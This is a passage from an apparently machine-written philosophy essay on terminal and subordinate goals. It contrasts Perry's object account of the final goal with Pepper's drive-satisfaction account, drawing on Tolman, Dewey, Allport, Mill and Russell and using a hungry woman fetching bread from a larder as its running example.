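# Terminal and Subordinate Goals in Purposive Agents: Is the Final Goal an Object or the Satisfaction of a Drive?

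## Purposive action and the candidates for its final goal

Purposive action is behaviour directed at a result, and most of it involves a series of goals. People walk to the station to catch a train, and catch the train to get to work. A subordinate goal is one that an agent pursues because it leads to another goal; writers on artificial intelligence call it an instrumental goal or a subgoal. A terminal goal, or final goal, is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. It can be hard to say which goal of an action is terminal, even when the action is very simple.

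A hungry person fetches a key, opens a larder, takes some bread, eats it and stops being hungry. She doesn't want the key for its own sake, but she may want the bread for its own sake or only because eating it will end her hunger. The American philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and Stephen Pepper disagreed about such cases. Perry held that the final goal is the object the agent pursues, while Pepper held that it is the satisfaction of the drive behind the action, which makes the bread one more means. Perry set out his theory in *General Theory of Value* (1926), and Pepper argued against it in *A Digest of Purposive Values* (1947). Perry restated his position in *Realms of Value* (1954), and Pepper returned to the question at greater length in *The Sources of Value* (1958).

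### Persistence and docility

The dispute grew out of attempts to define purpose from the outside, by how an agent behaves and not by what it feels. Pepper and the psychologist Edward Tolman used two marks. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), a doctoral dissertation on their definition, gives it this form: a result G is the purpose of what an agent does exactly when the agent both "persists until" G and is "docile" towards it. To persist until G is to vary one's responses, if the first of them does not bring G about, until one of them does. To be docile with respect to G is to tend, on certain later occasions, to reject the responses that failed before, and so to come more quickly to the one that works. ("Docile" has its old sense here: teachable.)

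The trip to the larder has both marks. Suppose the key is not on its hook. The hungry person shows persistence by looking in the drawer and then in her coat, where she finds it. If she goes straight to the coat the next time, she also shows docility.

In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman treated persistence alone as enough to make behaviour purposive. His example was an experiment in which Edward Thorndike shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. The kitten clawed, bit and squeezed, for eight or ten minutes if necessary, until a movement happened to work the catch, and then it went out and ate. Perry had argued that such behaviour is purposive because the kitten gradually learns which movement succeeds. Tolman replied that a kitten that never learned anything would still be hitting about in order to get out. A 1932 review of his *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* reports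 that he now defined purpose by persistence and docility together, and that even the single-celled *Paramecium* shows both in experiments.

I think the stricter definition is more useful for this question, because learning gives an observer a second way to find out which result matters to the agent, by looking at which acts persist and which drop out.

A falling stone has neither mark. It reliably reaches the ground by the shortest path, but it stays on any shelf in its way, and it does not improve with repetition. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), gave a deeper reason for denying it a purpose. The velocity of a falling body follows the law v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the fall began. The stone's velocity therefore depends on how long it has already fallen, and would be the same if there were no ground below. Similarly, when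 a moving body slows down and stops, the moment of rest may strike an onlooker, but it has no more part in producing the motion than any earlier moment. On Perry's account, something happens "for the sake of" a result when it happens at least partly because it leads to that result and not to some other.

A sceptic may answer that purposive behaviour is only a more complicated kind of falling. The psychologist Clark Hull, in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), quoted a version of this argument from Albert Weiss. Weiss supposed that every raindrop eventually reaches the ocean, dropping from leaf to leaf and running over or under the ground. One could say that the raindrop's purpose is to get there, but this would mean only that virtually every drop does. The raindrop is a better challenge than the stone because its route changes with the obstacles it meets. But a drop stuck in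 a hollow does not try another route, and having been stuck before does not help it get out. Weiss may well be right that purposive behaviour is entirely mechanical. Tolman thought so too, but he held that the kitten would still be acting with a purpose even if all its movements were predictable.

There is a harder case in between. Perry distinguished reaching an equilibrium from maintaining one. An ordinary clock reaches equilibrium when it runs down. A clock that rewound itself whenever the spring went slack would maintain one, and this is what organisms do. He wrote the pattern as

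O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

where O₁ is the organism's initial state, Eₐ is the action of the environment on it, and Oᵣ is a response that cancels that action. Hunger fits well: when food runs short an animal searches harder, which raises its chances of restoring what it has lost. But coughing fits as well, and a cough is a fixed reflex that clears the throat in much the same way each time. Restoring a state is therefore not yet purposive action in the sense defined above. The larder trip is purposive because the steps in the middle can vary and improve.

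### The parts of the act

Pepper divided a purposive act into named parts, and the dispute is over which part is the final goal.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | An internal state that sets the agent moving and fixes the conditions under which it comes to rest | Hunger |
| Anticipatory set | The expectation of what will answer the drive | Expecting that bread will do, and that there is some in the larder |
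| Subordinate acts | What the agent does on the way | Fetching the key, opening the door, taking the bread |
| Goal object | The thing or state of affairs that the agent goes after | The bread |
| Consummatory act | The activity that completes the purposive act | Eating |
| Quiescence | The state in which the drive has ceased to move the agent | No longer being hungry |

Pepper's own short summary, *Survival Value* (1969), describes a drive as a pattern of tensions that brings its own "conditions of satisfaction" with it. A drive may start inside the organism, as hunger and thirst do, or be set off from outside, by a sudden downpour or a nail in one's shoe. Its conditions of satisfaction supply a standard by which an act or object is correct to the extent that it helps meet them. Fetching the wrong key is a mistake by the standard of hunger, which no observer has to supply.

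Perry largely agreed with this. In *Motor-Affective Psychology*, a chapter of *Realms of Value*, he describes a drive as a readiness of nerve and muscle, backed by stored energy, that a specific occasion sets off. It differs from a reflex because the phases between start and goal can vary and because the agent learns how to reach the goal. So the two men could agree that a drive was moving a person to the larder and still disagree about her final goal.

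Pepper also distinguished appetitions from aversions. An appetition moves the agent towards something and often ends in a consummatory act that gives pleasure. An aversion moves the agent away from something painful or threatening and ends in relief. For example, a person who takes off her shoe to pull out a nail is not trying to get anything. Hunger is an appetition, but it has an aversive side because hunger pangs are unpleasant. If the final goal of the trip to the larder is the end of hunger, the trip begins to look like taking off the shoe, and anyone who holds that view has to explain how appetitions still differ from aversions.

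### Four candidates

The example offers four things that might be the terminal goal:

- the bread, which is what she went to the larder for;
- the eating, since bread that she could only look at would be no use to her;
- the end of hunger, since this is when the whole business stops;
- the pleasure that she gets from the meal.

Pleasure is the oldest answer, and the one both sides are most anxious to keep separate from their own. In *The Hormic Psychology*, the psychologist William McDougall distinguished three theories called hedonism. The first holds that past pleasure has "stamped in" the acts it accompanied, so they tend to recur. The second holds that present pleasure or pain prompts the agent to continue what it is doing or to get away. The third, the traditional theory, holds that people act to gain pleasure or avoid pain that they foresee. Only the third makes future pleasure the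 goal of the larder trip. If the first were true, pleasure would explain her habit of going to the larder, but it would not be her goal when she goes.

McDougall rejected the traditional theory for two main reasons. First, people sometimes act while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure. Second, the theory could apply, at most, to the highest animals, so human action would rest on a different principle from nearly all other animal action, which he thought evolution made unlikely. He held that striving comes first and that pleasure is incidental to it, in the search for food as elsewhere. The first reason is a good objection to the claim that *all* action aims at pleasure, but people may still sometimes eat for pleasure. The second is weaker, because a capacity for foresight could have evolved gradually and brought new goals with it.

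"Pleasure" is also ambiguous, as Perry's chapter shows. It can mean a bodily sensation, like the one that comes from scratching an itch, or a person's awareness of her own favourable response to something, as when she takes pleasure in a walk. A sensation could be a goal in its own right, just as bread or anything else could. Awareness of a favourable response is a less likely goal, because she must be responding to something, and that thing is the better candidate.

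Applying the two marks does not settle the matter. The dissertation on Tolman's and Pepper's definition considers seven objections and concludes that the definition survives six. The seventh concerns results that occur together as a matter of natural law. If G and H never occur without each other, then an agent that persists until G also persists until H, and an agent that gets quicker at reaching G also gets quicker at reaching H. The definition therefore gives the agent both goals or neither, although having one as a goal does not imply having the other. The dissertation proposes a major change to the definition to deal with this.

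Eating bread ordinarily ends hunger, so a hungry person's behaviour looks the same whether her final goal is to eat the bread or to end her hunger. To tell which goal she has, we need a situation that separates the two, such as one where eating doesn't relieve hunger or where hunger ends without eating. Experimenters can create such situations in the laboratory, and much of the later evidence comes from them.

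### What "satisfaction" and "object" can mean

Some of the disagreement between Perry and Pepper is about words, and it helps to take that part out first.

"Satisfaction" can mean fulfilment, where what an agent desires happens, whether or not the agent notices. If a mother wants her son to eat while she is away, her desire is fulfilled if he eats, even if she never hears about it. "Satisfaction" can also mean that a drive has been met and no longer moves the agent, or it can mean a feeling, such as contentment after a good meal.

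All of these can occur separately in the example. If she wants a slice of bread and eats one that is too small, her desire is fulfilled but she is still hungry. If she eats in a hurry while reading bad news, her hunger may go away without her feeling any pleasure. The smell of the loaf may please her before she eats any of it.

A drive can stop without being satisfied. Tolman pointed out in 1920 that his kitten might bruise itself so badly that fear replaced the urge to get food, and then run off and hide when the door opened. Or it might wear itself out. In both cases the search for food ends, but the purpose is not satisfied. Tolman counted a purpose as satisfied only if an act released by the drive itself had removed whatever was arousing the drive. (He wrote "fulfilled", but this report calls it the satisfaction of a drive, as distinct from the fulfilment of a desire.) The satisfaction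 account needs this condition, because without it someone who fainted from hunger while looking for bread would have achieved the final goal of the search.

"Object" is equally ambiguous. It can mean the physical thing (this loaf on this shelf), the outcome as the agent represents it (*that I eat some bread*), or a class of things any of which would do, such as bread, cheese or cold potatoes.

The object account is hard to take seriously if "object" means only a particular loaf, since almost anyone would accept the loaf next to it. It would also mean that a person who goes to an empty larder has no goal, although she is obviously looking for something. Taking the object to be the class of acceptable things avoids both problems, but then we need to explain why bread, cheese and potatoes belong to the same class. If the only explanation is that they all end hunger, then the drive determines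 what belongs to the class, and accepting that means accepting much of Pepper's view. Perry's position is strongest if the object is the outcome as the agent represents it. His view is then about the content of a desire, and a desire can be about bread whether or not there is any bread and whatever bread does to the stomach.

This last sense can become too broad. Someone can want her hunger to stop, and the end of hunger is then the outcome she represents. If every result a person could want counts as an object, the object account is true by definition and is no longer an objection to Pepper. It has content only as the claim that people and animals usually want things like bread, and only occasionally want the end of hunger itself.

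### What stops the act, what the agent wants, and what has value

The choice of words matters less than confusion among three questions. The first is what stops the behaviour, which is a question about causes. In the example, the answer is probably the end of hunger, though a ringing telephone would also stop it. The second is what the agent represents and wants, which is a question about the content of her mind. The third is what in the situation has value.

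Knowing what makes an agent stop does not by itself tell us what the agent wants. A falling stone stops at the ground but wants nothing. Tolman gives a better example, a man trapped in a burning hotel. If the man stays calm, he does not rush at every exit as the kitten does. He thinks of a door, then the corridor behind it, then stairs, and he moves when he pictures an open road to the outside. On Tolman's theory, his efforts will end when whatever aroused them is removed, but he is thinking of a way out. Someone who concludes that he was really after the removal of a stimulus needs the further premise that whatever brings a drive to rest is also what the agent is after. That premise may be true, but it needs an argument.

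Value is a further question. Suppose the bread has gone mouldy and will make her ill. She still wants it, and it may still end her hunger, but there is an obvious sense in which it is bad for her. Perry tied value to wanting. He held that value belongs to the object of an interest, which is why his chapter on motivation ends by insisting that an interest must have an object. Pepper tied value to the drive, whose conditions of satisfaction make acts and objects correct or incorrect. But in *Survival Value* he argued that natural selection is a second source of value. Selection favours the survival of the species, which in an emergency can demand a drastic sacrifice of satisfactions. So even if Pepper is right about what the hungry person is finally after, his own theory does not imply that getting it is the best thing that could happen.

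## How subordinate goals depend on the goal above them

The hungry person wants the key because of the bread. How much she wants it should therefore depend on how much difference the key makes to her chance of getting bread, and on how much she wants bread at the time. Multiplying the two gives the key's derived value, which is the value it gets from the goal it serves:

derived value of a means = (chance of the goal with the means − chance of the goal without it) × present value of the goal

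Suppose a woman wants the key to a larder so that she can get bread. Without the key, her chance of getting bread is 0.2 rather than 0, because somebody may have left the larder unlocked. With the key, it is 0.8 rather than 1, because there may be no bread inside. If bread is worth 10 to her, the key is worth (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6. After a large lunch, bread is worth only 1 to her, so the key is worth 0.6, even though it still opens the larder just as well.

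A means has value only to the extent that it raises her chance of reaching the goal. A key to a larder she knows is open is worth nothing to her, however hungry she is. If the larder is locked and she already has a key, a spare is also worth nothing. Losing both keys would still leave her worse off by 6, so we can't find the value of a set of means by adding up what each is worth when she already has the others.

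Means also have drawbacks. If she rates the nuisance of fetching the key at 1, the trip has a net value to her of 5 when she is hungry and −0.4 when she is full, so she goes only when she is hungry.

The same calculation works further down a chain. Suppose she has lost the key and has an even chance of finding it by searching her coat. The search is then worth 3, half the value of the key. Calculating directly from the bread gives the same answer, since the search raises her chance of bread from 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.3 × 10 = 3. Each uncertain link reduces the value passed down the chain, so a remote means is worth little unless the goal is worth a great deal.

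The chances in the formula can be the real ones or the ones the hungry person believes in. Perry (1954), in *The Object of Interest*, another chapter of *Realms of Value*, held that an interest in a means rests on a "mediating judgment", usually about cause and effect. For example, someone wants a drug because he judges that it cures insomnia. An interest in a remote object rests on a system of such judgments, any of which may be wrong. We therefore need the chances as the hungry person sees them to explain why she goes for a key, and the real chances to say how useful it is to her. If she has picked up the wrong key, its pull may be 6 and its usefulness zero.

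It is less clear what the 10 and the 1 measure. Perry, in *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, accepted that the value of food rises and falls with hunger, but he doubted that anyone could measure the strength of hunger on its own. Experimenters had counted how often an animal would cross an electrified grid to reach food. He objected that this measures its hunger only against its own dislike of pain. He proposed that an interest is strong to the extent that it takes precedence over the agent's other interests when they compete for a limited supply of energy. On this view, the numbers show only how strong her interests are relative to each other. We could multiply all of them by five, including the number for the trouble of fetching the key, and she would act the same way.

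An object can have present value because of a drive that a person expects to have later. A woman who has just eaten may still go and find the key, because she knows that she will be hungry tonight and that the house will be dark. The bread is already worth something to her as tonight's supper. Such planning makes it harder to tell what people are after, as the example of the miser will show.

The formula explains why the key loses value when the bread does, but not why the bread loses value. Pepper can apply the formula again, treating bread as a means to ending hunger, so that it has little value once the hunger is gone. Perry can say that an interest in bread varies in intensity, as every interest does, without getting its value from anything further. Experiments on outcome devaluation and incentive learning address a separate question, whether animals lower the value of a means as soon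 as its goal loses value.

### Why the chain has to end

If the key gets its value from the bread, something must have value of its own. Aristotle argued this at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.1–2). People make bridles for the sake of riding, and cavalrymen ride for the sake of winning wars. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he wrote, the series would go on forever and our desire would be empty and vain.

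We can test this by applying the formula to an endless chain of goals, each of which raises the chance of the next by 0.5. Each goal is then worth half as much as the one it leads to. The values could be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or ten times as large, or all zero, because the formula determines only how each value relates to the next. So the goals in an endless chain could have value, but nothing in the chain would explain why the agent wanted any of them.

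When subordinate goals form a circle with no final goal above them, all of them can turn out to be worthless. Suppose that a man eats only in order to work and works only in order to eat, and that each raises the chance of the other by 0.9. Working is then worth 0.9 times as much as eating, and eating is worth 0.9 times as much as working. So working is worth 0.81 times as much as itself, which is possible only if it is worth nothing. Eating is then worth nothing either, and Aristotle's phrase "empty and vain" accurately describes the man's desires.

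A real person's reasoning also ends somewhere because people stop thinking. A man who has saved money all his life may be unable to say what it is for. This doesn't show that he wants money for its own sake, since he may have forgotten the reason or never looked for one. The regress argument concerns what makes a goal motivating, and the point where someone runs out of answers is only weak evidence about that.

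The argument also does not show that all chains end in the same goal. Someone may eat to end her hunger, take off her shoe to end a pain and write to her sister out of affection, without any further goal that all three actions serve. Readers have often accused Aristotle of missing this. His defenders point out that he only says what follows *if* there is one end for which we want everything else. Later in the same book (I.7) he allows that there may be several ends, and he gives separate reasons for putting happiness above the others.

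Aristotle says that we choose honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, reports that the American philosopher John Dewey noticed a tension in the idea that an end can also be a means to a higher end. If a thing has value in itself, how can its value come from something else? The answer may be that only part of its value comes from something else, so a goal can be both terminal and subordinate. A woman who runs because she enjoys it and because it keeps her healthy might value running at 3 for its own sake and 2 for her health. If she learned that it did nothing for her health, she would still want to run, but less.

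Perry doubted that any interest is terminal by nature. A person may eat to live or live to eat, and may play a game for money or for fun. *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation* extends this doubt even to self-preservation, since it makes sense to ask what makes life worth living. This is consistent with the regress argument, which requires only that a given agent have some terminal goal at a given time.

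The argument also does not decide between Perry and Pepper. Its conclusion is that the trip to the larder has a final goal, and both men thought so. If someone asks the woman why she wants the bread, she will probably say that she is hungry. Pepper could take her answer to name a further goal, the end of hunger. But her hunger may only be the cause of her wanting bread, just as a bad mood may cause someone to want to be left alone.

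### Dewey's continuum of ends and means

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey described a continuum of ends and means and rejected the idea that subordinate goals all depend on a fixed final end. Whatever a person achieves has further effects, so every end is also a means to other things or an obstacle to them. People learn what an end is worth partly by finding out what it takes to achieve it, so they do not settle its value before they look for the means.

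He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. Some villagers first taste it after a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want more. Their method does produce pork, but it is absurd because they value the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it.

Dewey applied this even to ends that seem beyond question, such as health, which McDonald reports he did not consider an "absolute end in itself." People form a general idea of health from their experience of particular diseases and what overcomes them, and they have to fit health in with other goods. Dewey also held that the care someone takes over the means is better evidence of how much she values the end than what she says about it. This amounts to using the formula backwards. If the key raises her chance of bread by 0.6 and she will put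 up with trouble worth 3 to get the key, then bread must be worth at least 5 to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he likewise thought that we make moral progress by habitually revising our value judgments in response to their widest consequences for everyone.

Much of this is compatible with fixed ends. The villagers should stop burning houses to roast pork, because a house is worth far more than a dinner, but they may like pork as much as ever. They would be changing their plan and keeping their end. Dewey needs cases in which the end itself loses value. For example, a student who wants to be a surgeon may spend a month on the wards and find that she no longer wants it. One way to check is to ask whether she would take the job if she could skip the training. If she would, only the training has put her off; otherwise, her end has changed.

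Dewey faces a harder problem. The houses count against the pork because the villagers want somewhere to live. If that too mattered only as a means, and so did everything it led to, Aristotle's regress would start again. Dewey anticipated this objection and answered that a doctor can treat a patient without knowing the ultimate end of human life. The doctor examines the patient, finds out what is wrong and tries to put it right. In general, deliberation starts from a particular trouble and can stop when the trouble is over.

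This answer brings Dewey close to Pepper, since for both, a disturbed state now sets the standard for success. In *Survival Value*, Pepper praised Dewey's work on social situations and agreed that a problem shared by a group sets its own conditions of satisfaction. But in chapter 6 of *The Sources of Value*, he objected that a continuum of ends and means misdescribes what drives the act.

Suppose a hungry woman is looking for the key to a larder so she can get the bread inside. If she can't find the key, she tries the window instead, and she is as hungry as before. If she stops being hungry, she gives up on the key, the window and the bread together. Her subordinate goals depend on her hunger, and not the other way round. An account on which everything is equally an end and a means leaves out this one-way dependence, which is the main thing we need to know to predict what she will do next.

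Pepper seems right about a single act, but Dewey's view is more useful for choices between acts, where satisfying one drive can harm others. If the woman learns that the last of the bread is for her neighbour's children, she may decide to stay hungry. She is just as hungry as before, and her hunger still determines what would satisfy it, but it no longer determines what she does.

### When a means becomes an end

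In the cases so far, a subordinate goal has kept its value only as long as the goal above it has. The usual counterexample is the miser. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people wanted it only for what it would buy. Yet some come to want it for itself and would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought this happens by association, because money accompanies so many pleasures that people come to take pleasure in having it. He didn't think this refuted his view that people ultimately want only happiness, because for such a person money has become part of happiness. But this reply weakens his theory, because if anything a person comes to want for itself counts as part of his happiness, no miser could be a counterexample to it.

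In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, just as a tree grows from a seed but does not keep feeding on it. His term for this change, "functional autonomy", is the best known. He was arguing against McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few inborn instincts, and the psychoanalysts, who traced them to sex. He built on Robert Woodworth's idea that a "mechanism", a way of behaving that first served some drive, can become a drive itself.

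One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs the sea for income, but he longs for it more than ever. Another is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport's most careful example is a mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in her old age. Allport then removes these motives one at a time. The child grows up to be a criminal and a burden to her, the neighbours blame her for indulging him, and the law no longer holds her responsible, but she stands by him.

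Perry accepted the principle, cited Allport for it and described how the change might happen. In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, the change begins with a subordinate act, which a person performs only because of what she expects from it. If the act meets resistance, takes a long time or has to be repeated, she tends to become interested in the act itself. This interest is dependent at first, but it may later become independent and even replace the interest it came from. Suppose the hungry woman has been looking for the key for half an hour when someone hands her a sandwich. If she eats it and then goes on looking, she has, at least for the moment, an interest in finding the key. Allport reported similar experiments, in which people whom an experimenter had interrupted at a task went back to it despite considerable opposition.

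The change can be for better or worse. In Perry's examples, a physician who took up medicine for the money comes to care about his patients, and a public servant grows so ambitious that he forgets the public.

Pepper called the change an "independence mutation" and treated it as a problem in *The Sources of Value*. It is a problem for his theory in particular because, if a drive powers the subordinate acts that serve it, those acts should stop when the drive does. He stated the difficulty in chapter 7 but put off his solutions until chapter 11, after he had dealt with aversions. Aversions matter here because a miser who seems to love money may really be terrified of being poor.

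### Habit, hidden drive or new goal

Someone who explains goals by drives can account for the miser in four ways, and each explanation makes a different prediction about what would change his behaviour.

| Explanation | What keeps him saving | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The old drive still works unnoticed | He expects to need the things that money buys | A guaranteed supply of those things |
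| A different drive has taken over | He is afraid of poverty, say, or enjoys being known as rich | Lasting security, or neighbours who are not impressed |
| Habit | He has always put money aside on Fridays | Anything that breaks up the routine |
| Money has become a terminal goal | He wants to have money | Nothing, unless he stops caring about money itself |

If a man who hoards money receives a generous pension for life, fully believes in it, and starts to spend, he was saving for future needs or out of fear. If he goes on saving, those explanations become less plausible, though fear can persist without good reason and he may need years to get used to being safe. In a second case, the government withdraws the old banknotes and he knows that they will never buy anything again. If he exchanges them and hoards the new ones, he cares about purchasing power, which could be a terminal goal or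 still serve a drive. If he refuses to part with the old ones, he wants the notes themselves or is attached to them for some reason unrelated to money.

The chimpanzees Perry mentions don't settle the matter because nobody had put them in the second situation. They had learned to use poker chips to get food from a vending machine, and they would work for chips and hoard them even when the machine was unavailable. Perry took this as a case of a means becoming an end. But a chimpanzee that expected the machine to be available again would have had good reason to save its chips, just as a person has reason to keep money when the shops are shut.

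Telling a habit from a goal takes a different test, based on the two marks of purpose, varied attempts and learning. A goal, even a new one, should produce both. If a workman who wants a clean joint breaks his best chisel, he will find another way to make the joint and remember it next time. A habit tends to produce the same movements whether or not they achieve anything.

Much of Allport's animal evidence looks like habit by this test. Rats that had learned a long and difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short and easy one. They were still inclined to take the long path, but an animal that wanted something at the end of it would do better to take the short one. In another experiment, a researcher put collodion, a sticky film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation,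 but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. Nothing suggests that they had acquired a new goal of having clean ears. Allport grouped these cases with the sailor and the workman, and also with tics, phobias and a mollusc's continued burrowing in time with the tides for several days after its removal to a laboratory. All of these outlast their original causes, but some, such as tics, are not things that a person pursues.

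He also reported that rats often perform an act they learned when hungry even after they have eaten their fill. This could be habit too, but the food may still have some value to them. In the larder example, the key was still worth 0.6 to the woman after lunch, and she would have fetched it if it had been within reach. To show that an act no longer depends on its old goal, an experimenter has to make the goal worthless to the animal, or make the act so demanding that a small remaining value could not explain it.

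The human examples are more convincing as cases of a goal, because the sailor and the mother would presumably go to some trouble and try more than one way to get what they want, but they are less convincing as cases of independence. Allport rules out hunger as the sailor's motive, but the man may miss the company or hate desk work. McDougall could say that the mother's parental instinct was slow to awaken. Both examples are also sketches of familiar types rather than records of observed people.

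A critic can always suggest another drive, but the suggestion is worth taking seriously only if something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain could satisfy that drive. Fear of poverty passes this test because a pension might calm it, but a "drive to hoard" that only hoarding could satisfy fails. A critic who falls back on such a drive has conceded Allport's point that hoarding no longer depends on the motives it grew from. Perry and Pepper would still disagree about the miser. Perry would say that he now wants money, and Pepper would say that he has a new drive and wants to satisfy it.

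## The case that the final goal is satisfaction

Pepper would give the miser a new drive because he held that every purposive act ultimately aims at satisfying some drive, whatever else the agent pursues on the way. He argued this in chapter 9 of *The Sources of Value* (1958), "The Goal and the Problem of Terminal Value". He begins with the goal object and what he called the "quiescence pattern", discusses Tolman and Perry, concludes that the goal object is not terminal, and ends with pleasure as the goal of appetition.

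Four observations about hunger support his conclusion:

- Different foods will end the same hunger.
- Food stops being attractive once the hunger has gone, although the food has not changed.
- A hungry person who has got hold of some food does not stop there. She goes on until she is no longer hungry.
- If something she ate leaves her as hungry as before, she treats it as a mistake and tries something else.

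The arguments below are a reconstruction that follows the plan of Pepper's chapter and the theory he restated in later papers. Only the steps and examples attributed to him by name are his own.

### One drive, many objects

Suppose the hungry woman finds cheese in the larder but no bread. She eats the cheese and goes back to what she was doing. If her final goal was bread, the trip failed and the cheese was a consolation. If it was to end her hunger, the trip succeeded by a different route, just as climbing in through the window would have been a different route to the bread. Since she doesn't go on looking for bread, it seems more natural to say that she succeeded.

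In *Instincts and Their Vicissitudes* (1915), Sigmund Freud defined an instinct (*Trieb*, which many translators now render as "drive") as having a source in the body, a pressure that moves the person to act, an aim and an object. The aim is always satisfaction, which the person can get only by removing the stimulation at the source. The object is whatever makes satisfaction possible, and Freud thought it the most variable part of an instinct. A person may change it any number of times, and one object may serve several instincts at once. Freud contrasted instincts with stimuli from outside, such as a strong light, which a person can escape by moving away. A person can't escape hunger that way, so the pressure lasts until something changes in the body.

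The argument from substitution works well for hunger and thirst but is weak for love. Freud allowed that an instinct can become so closely attached to one object that it no longer moves to others, and called this "fixation". A father who has lost his daughter in a crowd, for example, will not settle for another child. Pepper could reply that the father's drive has very narrow conditions of satisfaction, which only she can meet, but then we can't specify the drive without mentioning her. We can describe hunger without mentioning bread, by the empty stomach and the hours since breakfast, and then find out which foods end it.

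Even with hunger, Perry can say that the object was "something to eat" all along, and Pepper can reply that only hunger puts bread and cheese in the same class. But whatever explains why an agent wants certain things need not be something the agent wants. Pepper himself described drives in *Survival Value* as products of natural selection, so selection explains why bread ends hunger and gravel does not. If whatever explains why foods belong to the same class were always the final goal, the final goal of eating would be the survival of the species, and the end of hunger would be another means to it.

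Pepper distinguished the satisfaction of a drive from its biological function, and he could give a good reason for doing so. A man who lives on sweets may be ruining his health, but as long as the sweets end his hunger, he has no tendency within that act to try anything else. If they left him hungry, he would. Hunger, rather than the survival of the species, corrects his behaviour. This saves Pepper's position if the final goal is whatever corrects behaviour, but that assumption needs its own argument.

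Half a loaf is left on the table after the meal, but the woman is no longer hungry and no longer wants it. While she was hungry, swapping one food for another made little difference to her behaviour. An experimenter who found this pattern would conclude that hunger controls the behaviour.

Someone who seeks bread only when hungry need not be aiming to end her hunger. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still wants to swim then. If the desire has gone by moonrise, she loses nothing by not swimming. Similarly, a woman may want bread for supper only if she still wants it at supper time. Her desire is for bread, even though she loses nothing by going without it if she turns out not to be hungry.

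The satisfaction account still has some advantage here because it predicts that the bread will lose its attraction, whereas the object account needs the added assumption that this particular desire depends on hunger. However, the satisfaction account also predicts that anything else that ended her hunger would do just as well as food, which is a much riskier prediction.

### Going on until the hunger stops

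If the loaf were the terminal goal, the woman would stop once she had it in her hands. Instead she cuts a slice, eats it, cuts another, and stops partway through the loaf. Nothing about the bread determines where she stops. Perry can answer that her object was to eat some bread rather than to have it, but then we need to know how much. If she wants to eat enough, we have to say what it must be enough for, and the obvious answer makes hunger part of the description of the object.

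Bertrand Russell defined the purpose of behaviour by the result that ends it. In the third lecture of *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he described a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of movements that tends to bring about some result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. That result, which normally brings temporary quiescence, is the purpose of the cycle, and the animal desires it for as long as the cycle lasts. Russell wanted to explain desire without assuming that an animal pictures the future. In his view, the primitive element in desire is a push away from the present state rather than a pull towards an imagined one.

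If a purpose is whatever satisfies a drive, too many things count as purposes. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if a punch in the stomach took away a man's appetite, the punch would then be what he had wanted. The view also has trouble excluding things that have no purposes. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The pendulum moves until it reaches a certain state and then stops, but only the woodpecker has a goal.

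Pepper can deal with the pendulum better than Russell can, because his definition of purpose also requires docility, the ability to learn. A pendulum never gets better at reaching its lowest point, but a woodpecker can learn which trees are worth visiting.

The requirement also excludes some human cases that Russell's definition lets in. Suppose a man plays chess every evening until he is tired and then goes to bed. Tiredness ends the playing, but he does not look for harder opponents to tire himself sooner, and if he is still fresh at midnight, he doesn't think the games have failed.

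The hungry woman sometimes learns better ways to stop being hungry. She may find that porridge keeps hunger away longer than toast, and choose it before a long morning's work. But when she goes out to dinner, she probably doesn't order whatever will fill her fastest. Judging by what she learns, ending hunger seems to be the goal of some meals and, at others, only the point at which she stops eating.

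Tolman drew a more general conclusion in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). He held that a hungry rat ultimately demands a state of its own body, which he called "physiological quiescence". The rat seeks food because it has a readiness, partly inborn and partly learned, to treat food as the way to that state. An aversion, in his theory, is a demand against a physiological disturbance, such as injury. Food is therefore a subordinate goal for Tolman, like the key in the larder example.

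In 1920 he had said only that a purpose is satisfied when an act removes whatever aroused it. That the animal *demands* this removal is a further claim, which his two marks of purpose do not establish because of the difficulty that *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* raised about results that always occur together.

### The object as a guess

A man feels restless and decides that he wants salted nuts. He eats a handful and feels more restless than before. Then he drinks a glass of water and the feeling stops. The nuts were fine, and he got what he went for. Yet he may well say that nuts weren't what he wanted, and the next time he feels like this he will probably drink water first.

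This is a harder case for Perry than the loaf and the cheese. In *The Object of Interest*, Perry held that cognition gives an interest its object. On this view, the man wanted nuts when he was thinking of nuts, and later wanted water when he thought of water. But describing this as two successive desires leaves out that the same thing was bothering him all afternoon and that he was wrong about what it was.

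Russell relied heavily on mistakes of this kind. He argued that we notice our dissatisfaction but learn only from experience what will end it, so when we say what we want, we are offering a theory. In his example, a man whose lover has jilted him wants to make her suffer but is too vain and too civilised to admit it. He feels an aimless restlessness and decides that he wants to travel round the world. The East disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her too, and then he enjoys tropical islands and Chinese art much more.

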